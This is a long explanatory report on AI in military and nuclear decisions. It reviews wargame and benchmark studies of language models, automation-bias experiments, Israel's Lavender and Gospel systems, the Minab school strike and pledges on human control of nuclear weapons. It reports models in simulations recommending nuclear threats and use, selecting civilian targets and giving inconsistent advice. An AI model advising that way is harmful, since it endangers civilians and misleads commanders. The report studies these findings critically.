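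League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and claim little. They removed both the menu and the fixed goals, so they cannot tell which change produced the calm. An earlier result complicates their suggestion that goals drive escalation. When Rivera and colleagues removed the countries' goals, or told the models that the simulation was low-stakes, each model's general trend stayed much the same. Their models still chose from a fixed menu, so the menu remains a possible cause of escalation. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one model, with and without a menu and with and without goals, which would do much to settle the question. They regard this experiment as the cheapest of their three priorities.

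### One decision at a time

A benchmark asks a model many separate questions instead of having it play through a game. The think tank CSIS has produced two. The 2025 version tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, the models differed widely from one another and were most aggressive when acting for the United States or the United Kingdom.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the follow-up, produced with Scale AI, which holds the Thunderforge contract. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the team varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional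 threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, use and threats ranged from 8% of answers for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this readily could help make such threats seem normal.

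GPT-5.2 took part in both this benchmark and Payne's tournament, which allows a rough comparison. A long game offers more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does. If a model chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently on each turn, the chance that it would do so at least once in 20 turns, roughly the average length of GPT-5.2's games, would be

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The same model can appear cautious in one test and reckless in another. GPT-5.2 reached Payne's "tactical use" band in 64% of its games. Some of the difference from the benchmark may come from the threats that Payne counts in that band. The rest presumably comes from his games' deadlines, opponents and territory rule, which the benchmark lacks.

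The models' choices also varied with the country they represented. They chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when acting as North Korea, 20% as Pakistan and 10% as the United States. These differences could reflect prejudice picked up in training or sound knowledge, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small set of longer answers, the models mentioned China's no-first-use policy in a quarter of the responses where they acted as China. Jensen and colleagues point out that their study design cannot show which differences are appropriate.

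The models' tendencies in one kind of decision did not carry over to others. Nearly all answers advised countries without nuclear weapons against building them. Yet on arms control, GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate about 70% of the time, partly because the only options were "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When the team repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 proposed cooperation with conditions, which is probably the answer a diplomat would give first.

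### Asking the same question again

The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. Jensen and colleagues changed only the order of the options between the five runs of each prompt, yet for most escalation prompts a model's answers did not all match.

| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear option in some runs, not in others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
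| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a staff officer who asks once sees only one of them. If a model would recommend a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks once has an 80% chance of missing that recommendation, and an officer who asks five times has a 33% chance. Two officers in the same headquarters could accurately report opposite advice from the same software to their commander.

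Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, but not whether they are biased. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. League and Dawson compare the problem to a butcher who weighs the same steak a hundred times with his thumb on the scale and gets a precise reading that is too high.

Wording had a smaller and less consistent effect. In some prompts, Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. They also cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, altered the models' decisions. They report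 that Touchent found some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

For a headquarters, the models' inconsistency is probably a bigger practical problem than their average rate of escalation. A commander can adjust for advice that is always hawkish much more easily than for advice that changes when someone rephrases the question.

### Whom the models would attack

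Escalation scores also don't show whether the proposed attacks are lawful, which commanders need to know. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and he recorded how often the models failed to do so.

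All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall also scored the strikes by their likely civilian casualties, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. He concludes that when an armed force picks a model, it also picks a level of legal and moral risk.

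These were unmodified commercial models that acted as countries in a game, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how a military version would behave. In a real headquarters, a lawyer should remove civilian targets from the list, but would have about four times as many to catch with one model as with another. The lawyer would also have to catch more damaging ones as the crisis continued, when everyone would be tired.

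### Prompts that reduce escalation

Some researchers think the alarm is exaggerated. Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, used Rivera's game to look for simple ways to reduce escalation. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be especially hard to restrain.

One method was to lower the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. The other was to add a short instruction to the prompt. The researchers ran each version ten times.

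| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Added: 50 words of research on escalation | Not given | −8% |
| Added: reflect on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Added: reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The original version averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six across all ten games. The instruction to reflect on de-escalation reduced that to zero. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

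The experiment shows that users have some control and that the escalation in the original game was not a fixed property of the model, but it gives less support to the policy conclusion. Escalation scores still rose over the 14 days in every version, only more slowly. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that had stopped defending its country would have scored well. An instruction that lowers escalation is also easy to reverse. A staff that wants aggressive options can ask for them, and a few words that somebody added months ago may tilt the advice without the commander's knowledge.

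Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most probable answer more often, which helps only if that answer is a good one. In the 2025 CSIS benchmark, the models ran at a temperature of zero, and their answers still differed on when to escalate.

### What the models have read

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, find it unsurprising that models escalate. The classic works on nuclear strategy in their training data are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after the first strike. Because deterrence depends on being believed, governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. They voice their doubts in private meetings, so those doubts never become training data.

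Fiction may add to the imbalance, since thrillers tend to be about crises that escalate, but this is a guess that none of these experiments tests. Panda and Reddie concede that the explanation from strategy texts is also untested. To test it, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models on different collections of text and have them play the same games.

There is some direct evidence that models repeat what they have read. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that does this would be of little use to a planner who wants a fresh view of a new crisis, and the repetition would be hard to spot if the crisis had no famous precedent.

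Later training can counteract the influence of the text a model first learned from. GPT-4-Base, the only model in the 2024 games not trained on human feedback, escalated most. The deadline games suggest that such training raises the threshold for escalation but does not rule escalation out.

### Playing a president and advising a staff

In most of these experiments, the model makes the decisions. It receives a role, a rival and a list of moves, and its choice takes effect immediately. A military staff using a language model for decision support would instead ask it for options and their risks, and people would choose among them. A nuclear threat that a model lists as one option, with its dangers explained, does not have the same effect as one it carries out in a simulation.

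The CSIS benchmark comes closer, because the model has to make a recommendation. But it must choose one answer from a fixed list, and it can't consult an ally, send a private message or ask for more intelligence. Jensen and colleagues also expect a working system, with its own instructions, documents and tools, to behave differently from the bare models they tested, and they want each system tested separately. No results from such tests are public for Maven, Agent Network or Thunderforge.

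Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. That is a sound objection to using the results to predict wars. The results are still relevant to someone deciding whether to buy the model as an adviser, because that buyer needs to know how the model tends to behave.

Using a model only as an adviser is safer only if people still make the decisions themselves. If they tend to accept its first suggestion, the headquarters will tend to act as the model would. The missing experiment would give groups of officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions. Commanders and legislators need to know how the advice affects those decisions, which a count of the model's own moves does not measure.

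### When both sides take such advice

A model's advice might seem reasonable on its own and still be dangerous when the enemy is taking similar advice. This risk is hypothetical, since nobody has observed two governments handle a crisis this way.

Suppose both headquarters in the launcher war ask a model how to answer each enemy move, and each model tends to recommend a response *r* times as strong as that move. After *n* responses, the violence is *rⁿ* times its original level. If *r* is 1.1, each response is only 10% stronger than the last, but ten of them multiply the violence by about 2.6. Each government could approve every step as moderate and still reach a level of fighting that neither had chosen. If *r* is 0.9, ten responses reduce the violence to about a third.

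Speed makes the first case worse because ten responses that used to take a month might take a day, which would leave little time for leaders to call each other or for anyone to notice the trend. Fujimoto and Benz similarly argue that the speed, autonomy and unpredictability of military AI create new ways for conflicts to escalate, which existing ideas about deterrence may not cover.

Wrong forecasts could also raise *r*. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' next moves by an average of 43 points on his scale. An adviser with that bias would recommend bold moves, assuming the enemy would take them calmly. Gemini overestimated its opponents' moves by 55 points, and an adviser that expects the worst may recommend striking first. Accidents, which occurred in 86% of the games, added to the confusion because only the side that had one knew it was an accident.

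The games that models played against themselves did not all end the same way. When Claude played Claude, the game reached the nuclear options on the menu by turn four and was over by turn seven. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Each model played itself only once, and the two games used different scenarios. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes other experiments, which examine how models use messages to set up informal rules between themselves. Such rules could keep *r* below one.

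A government cannot measure *r* in advance, because half of it depends on an enemy's software, instructions and habits, which the enemy will keep secret. But it can test its own system against many kinds of opponent, including ones that bluff, panic or have accidents, and set a minimum time between a recommendation and a decision to escalate. That delay would lose some of the speed for which the Pentagon is buying these systems.

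## Does human approval amount to human judgement?

Commanders usually answer worries about military AI by saying that a person always makes the final decision. Admiral Cooper said so during the war with Iran, and retired officers repeated it in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026). One of them, David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. He said the standard that matters is whether people keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, favoured using AI to help select targets because his analysts had never had time to examine everything they collected.

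The assurance is probably true, since no public evidence shows US software ordering a strike on Iran by itself. But a person can approve a strike without having judged it. Witnesses made this point to Congress in September 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### What the law asks of the person who approves

An officer judging a proposed strike needs time to examine it, some information from outside the system that recommended it, an understanding of what the software cannot detect, and the freedom to refuse. The law of war requires much the same. Its main rules on attacks are in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

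Distinction means directing attacks only at military targets. Suppose the software recommends bombing a building because a database lists it as a barracks. An officer who checks the recommendation against the same database confirms only that the software read the record correctly. To confirm that soldiers live there, she needs a new image or a report from another source.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software may estimate that a strike on a launcher will kill four civilians. Whether four is excessive depends on the military value of destroying the launcher, which the officer has to judge. She also has to know the assumptions behind the estimate. An estimate based on peacetime population data may miss families who have moved into a cellar next door.

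Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. This takes time and the authority to say no. An officer may formally have that authority but rarely use it if her superiors judge her by the number of targets struck.

The law requires commanders to do what is feasible and generally judges them on the information reasonably available at the time, so a mistaken strike is not automatically a crime. A planner who puts a fixed building on a target list weeks ahead has far more time to check it than a crew under missile fire, which may have only seconds to decide. AI can also make more checks feasible. If software can compare old and new images of a thousand sites in an afternoon, a headquarters that owns it has less excuse for relying on old images.

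These three duties concern how to attack, and none of them covers whether a president should accept an offer of terms. The UN Charter governs whether a state may go to war at all. A headquarters could therefore review every target properly even if its government should never have widened the war.

### Eighty-six seconds or half an hour

A day has 86,400 seconds, so one reviewer working without a break on the roughly 1,000 targets of the Iran war's first day would have had about 86 seconds per target. Twenty reviewers working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes for each. The general formula is

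time per target = reviewers × time available ÷ targets

The number of reviewers and the time they had are not public. If 20 people had spent ten 12-hour days reviewing the list before the war, each target would have received an average of 2.4 person-hours of review.

A longer staff review does not necessarily give the commander more time. If an image specialist, a lawyer and a commander must all look at each target, and only one commander may approve targets that day, he still has only 86 seconds for each. That might be enough if he can rely on careful work by the others, but even an hour would not help if each of them assumes that somebody else has checked the image.

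Schogol cites the slower pace, 2,000 targets in 96 hours, from Stanley's sworn declaration. At that pace, a single reviewer would have had just under three minutes per target, and a team of 20 would have had about 58 minutes. These rates don't establish whether the review was careful or careless.

The number of recommendations that reviewers reject would be more informative, provided the number of wrong recommendations was also known. Suppose an audit finds that 5% of the software's recommendations were wrong, but reviewers rejected only 1%. Even if every rejection was correct, they missed four out of five errors. An armed force could also plant errors in an exercise and count how many the reviewers catch. No such figures are public for Maven.

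### Cadets, civilians and ten seconds

The best evidence on how future officers respond to AI advice comes from West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 civilians from nine countries, surveyed in 2022. The civilians were at most 25 years old and had attended university, which made them similar to the cadets in age and education.

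Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had a guide to three features: the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more with part of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be hidden completely.

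Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. In the remaining rounds, they learned that their team could not reach them and received no advice. Kahn and colleagues randomly varied the type of adviser, whether the survey described it as extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and whether its advice was correct.

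| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, average | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed it after advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed it after advice from a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |

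The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the civilians. The cadets responded to how well the adviser had supposedly been tested, but hardly to whether it was a human or a machine. Neither factor made a significant difference to the civilians' answers. The paper's descriptive tables give higher switching rates without explanation, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, but the ratio between the groups is similar in both sets of figures.

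The 3.9% and 9.0% figures appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, so they probably understate how often participants followed wrong advice. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time, or about once in twelve rounds. That was still much less often than civilians, at 18.2%.

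Both groups also seemed to reject correct advice about 45% of the time, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. This figure is harder to interpret. They say the analysis covers advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but it includes about as many rounds as it would if it covered nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice. If so, participants who kept an answer that was right from the start would count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's own answer.

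Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. A rule that officers should always prefer their own judgement would not have saved the passengers.

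### Why the cadets' caution may not carry over

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes work with AI, may explain why the cadets were less prone to automation bias. They concede that they cannot prove this, since people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians scored 52% in practice, which is close to guessing when there are only two possible answers, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice. The gap in automation bias remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but one practice score can't capture every other difference between the two groups.

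The cadets' response to the stated testing is a less reassuring sign of well-calibrated trust than Kahn and colleagues suggest. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect, so an "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as one still undergoing testing. The cadets were relying on a description unrelated to the quality of the advice in front of them. This habit would help them in an army with honest and thorough testing, but it would mislead them if the description came from a sales brochure or from tests in different conditions.

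The experiment may also have made independent thinking easier than it is at work, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer who opens a ranked list of targets sees the system's answer first. The experiment did not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no alert. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate, so officers might be more likely to miss the rare mistakes of a good targeting tool.

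A more basic difference between strategic advice and aircraft recognition is that a president weighing advice to bomb a capital cannot look up the right answer. In the easier rounds, the cadets could find it by comparing the picture with a guide. The harder rounds came closest to the president's situation because participants could not always verify the advice, but Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias for that reason. No one could honestly describe such strategic advice as extensively tested, either. The cadets' good habit of asking how well a system has been tested would give them reason to distrust the advice, but they still would not know whether this particular recommendation was wrong.

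### What the commander never sees

A system can influence a decision well before anyone approves it. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), by two researchers at the National Defense University, describes how this happens as software takes on more of the work. At first the software finds patterns and makes recommendations that people actively weigh. Later it also ranks the options, filters the information and arranges the choices before anyone looks at them. The officer still has the authority to decide but has become more of a supervisor.

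Suppose that analysts have found 40 possible launchers and the screen shows the commander the ten that the software ranks highest. He can reject any of the ten, but he can't consider the other 30 unless he knows to ask for them. If the ranking favours targets that aircraft can reach quickly, a launcher parked beside a clinic may come first, and the screen may not show the option of waiting until it drives away. The commander may then weigh the strike carefully without learning that he could wait.

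The way the software presents an option can also affect how carefully a commander judges it. "Launcher, 90%" looks reassuring beside a single shape under the trees, but if the percentages are accurate, a commander who approves 1,000 such targets should expect about 100 of them to be something else. He might be more careful if the screen presented the same information as the number of errors he had probably approved that day.

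At the strategic level, software could summarise a week of diplomatic messages and offer three choices: widen the bombing, keep it steady or pause for two days. If the summary omits a hint that the enemy would talk through a neutral country, the president's advisers may debate those choices at length without considering talks. A human aide could also miss the hint in one briefing, but a default setting in a shared platform can cause similar omissions at every headquarters that uses it.

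Annett and Giordano add that feedback may pass through the same system. After a strike, the system may record the listed building as destroyed and count this as a success, even if the list was wrong about who was inside. Commanders may then become more confident in a system that has just failed. The essay calls the effects on people's thinking "measurable" but gives no measurements, so it describes what could go wrong without showing how often it does.

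Some of this is easy to counter. A staff can write down its own view before reading the software's output, as the West Point participants did. It can also ask for the options the program discarded and have a few officers prepare a plan from the raw reports. All of these steps take time, and the staff would have to defend them to commanders who bought the software to save time.

### Lavender and Gospel

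Israel's use of Lavender, which scores people, and Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, shows how much can depend on a choice made before anyone approves an individual strike. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of Lavender based on interviews with six intelligence officers. The officers said it had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and some reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike, mainly to confirm the target was a man. They also said a sample check had found the system wrong in about one case in ten.

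If that is accurate, the approval would have caught few errors, because most people the system wrongly marked would also have been men. The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that its analysts had to examine each target independently, and that the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack.

Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They believe Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. They make this point in a footnote and leave the wider controversy aside, so the footnote does not settle how long reviewers spent.

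Much of the judgement may happen before anyone reviews a name. Suppose a system scores people on how likely they are to be fighters. Of the 1,000 people who score above 90, 95% are fighters, and of the 2,000 who score between 80 and 90, 70% are. A commander who sets the threshold at 90 puts 50 people who are not fighters on the list, and lowering it to 80 adds 600 more. An officer who later reviews one name may see nothing unusual, even though the lower threshold has made it much less likely that any given person on the list is a fighter. Whoever chose the threshold bears a large share of the responsibility.

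Less is known about how people reviewed Gospel's proposals. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 in a day, half of which were attacked. The other half may have failed a careful review, or the air force may have had other priorities. Even a correctly labelled building may have civilians inside when the bomb falls, so Gospel's users would have had to check for them separately each time.

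No public account of either system includes the records that would settle the dispute, such as how long reviewers spent on each case, what they looked at, and how many proposals they rejected.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in the country's south. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

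The known failures behind the strike on the Iranian school came before the attack, when people and software put the school on a list of targets. The fullest account of these failures comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke to Bloomberg, as the Pentagon has not published its report. However, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer thought the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

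The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images indicate that walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound by 2017, and one from 2018 shows bright murals and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used a seven-year-old image in which the school was not visible. This seems inconsistent with the clear commercial image from 2018, and the public accounts do not explain the discrepancy.

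Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours. With Maven, much of the work took minutes, the officials said. They added that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first blow had left less time to finalise the targets.

None of this shows that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point. Maven also contains much ordinary software that could have carried an old record forward. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. It also reported that Claude, the language model then used with Maven, did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest. Nobody has publicly shown that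 Claude played any part in selecting the school.

The strongest claim about AI came from the officials, who told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had depended too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

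CNN's sources gave a different account. According to The New Arab's summary of CNN's report, the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence, but people ignored them for "expediency". On that account, staff had the warning they needed, whereas if Bloomberg's sources are right, they misunderstood what the software could do. The accounts could both be true if the alerts were in a different program from the one staff relied on.

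The difference matters for preventing another such strike. Since Minab, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some. They could help staff who wrongly believed that Maven already made these checks, but staff who dismissed earlier alerts might dismiss the new ones too, unless the system blocked approval until someone had examined a recent image.

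There were also fewer people to object, because Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the school site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. They included mapping the civilians around a target and looking for less dangerous ways to strike it. The officials could not tell whether a review would have caught the mistake.

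Armed forces have made this kind of error without modern AI. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed outdated maps and databases. China never accepted that explanation. Slower planning would not have corrected the Minab record, which had been wrong for years, but staff who spent longer on each site would have had more chances to notice a football pitch.

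The legal findings focus on verification and do not depend on how much AI contributed. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. It concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe that this attack and another the same day were war crimes, namely indiscriminate attacks that harmed civilians. The mission's report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes, but courts could later use it as evidence.

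Central Command received the internal investigation's findings in April, an official said in a report carried by the American television station KEYT. The official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way, so the 30 days would not yet have begun even if the bill were law.

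## How far should AI enter nuclear decisions?

Governments are closer to agreement on AI's role in the use of nuclear weapons than on its role in any other strategic decision. The United States, China, Britain and France have all said that people will stay in control of that decision. They have said much less about the software those people might rely on to detect an attack. An outdated database entry put a school in Minab on a target list, and a president considering a nuclear launch would have far less time to check the information he was given.

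### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Much of the American system is secret, but its outline is well known.

If Russia fired a missile at the United States, infrared satellites would spot the hot exhaust within about a minute, and ground radars would pick it up some minutes later. Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, would judge whether the signals were real. If they thought so, a conference call would connect the president with his defence secretary and senior commanders. On the call, the head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces, would explain the options. Only the president can order a launch, and nobody else has to agree. He would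 prove his identity with a code, a command centre would send out the order, and crews would check that it was genuine before carrying it out. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast would take perhaps half that.

| Step | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Pick out missile exhaust from sunlight and fires | Miss a launch or report one that never happened |
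| Assessment | Combine satellite and radar data into one estimate | Give a confident estimate based on a faulty sensor |
| Conference | Summarise intelligence and draft options | Leave out an option, such as waiting or calling Moscow |
| President's order | Nothing, under Strategic Command's stated policy | Start a nuclear war that no person chose |
| Execution | Route messages around damaged links | Delay or corrupt an order, including an order to stop |

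General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, told a defence intelligence conference in October 2024 that he expected AI to help leaders handle a growing volume of data and decide sooner, but that it must never make the decision for them. The command has not published a list of the steps that already use AI.

Cotton also called for research into the indirect ways in which AI might enter nuclear decisions. These could be hard to notice. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise Russian troop movements for a conventional war plan, and an officer might later copy the summary into a briefing for the president. AI would then have helped to shape a nuclear decision without being installed in a nuclear system. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) therefore covers AI in "nuclear-related" weapon systems as well as nuclear ones.

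### The alarm of September 1983

A rule that only a human may order a launch does not prevent false warnings. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. It rated the alarm as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction, partly because ground radar showed nothing and partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust.

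Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. If he had reported the alarm as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to launch, so a rule requiring humans to give the launch order would have been satisfied even if the leaders had started a nuclear war by mistake.

The Soviet software was not AI in the modern sense, and newer software might have detected the error by comparing the signal with the angle of the sun. Petrov's second reason would have been harder to automate because it depended on what Americans would want to achieve with a first strike. A current language model would probably produce the same argument, since it appears in many accounts of the incident, but that would not show that the model could recognise a kind of false alarm that nobody had written about. The argument could also fail, because an enemy that knew its opponent dismissed small attacks could begin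 with one.

The options given to a president need as much care as the warning. If staff drafted them with a model that avoided concessions as much as the models in Payne's simulated crises did, the list might include no way to back down. Few people would call the result a machine's decision, because the president would still have chosen freely from the list.

### What governments have promised

Governments have used two main forms of words, and the difference between them matters for everything that comes before the launch order.

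The broader one dates from 2022, when the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This would cover assessing a warning and briefing a president ("informing"), as well as transmitting his order ("executing"). The three governments did not define "critical", so they could argue that a program which filters satellite data is not critical as long as an officer looks at the result.

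President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping used narrower wording when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their agreement was valuable because China had not taken part in the 2022 statement and the two countries agree on little else about nuclear arms. But it covers only the decision itself, so either government could let software assess warnings and rank targets without breaking its word.

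Congress included a related principle in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act mentions the functioning of weapons, checks that orders are genuine, and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. These safeguards mostly apply after the president has decided, and the list does not include early warning. The policy statement also sets no penalty for an agency that ignores it.

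In April 2026, President Trump told Time magazine, "It's a decision that a president has to make -- assuming he's competent," according to the ABC News report *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026). Lee presents this as a remark about lethal decisions in general. Trump may have had nuclear weapons in mind, since presidents do not personally approve most strikes, but this is unclear from the quotation. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would put into law that nuclear decisions rest solely with the president.

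Russia has not made these promises. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which by most accounts would let a few officers in a bunker retaliate if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Perimeter dates from the 1980s, so a government can automate much of the launch process without modern AI. A pledge that mentions only AI might not cover such a system.

None of the promises comes with inspections, and it is hard to see how any could. A government might count warheads from satellite photographs, but it cannot see whether a Chinese or American officer questions a computer's assessment or merely passes it on. Each side would have to trust what the other says about some of its most secret equipment.

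### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico tried to turn these separate promises into a general expectation. Consultations began in July, and in October 2025 Mexico introduced a draft resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. The UN General Assembly lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as fellow sponsors, and others joined later. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record of the debate, Mexico assured the other delegations that the text would cost nothing and create no new body.

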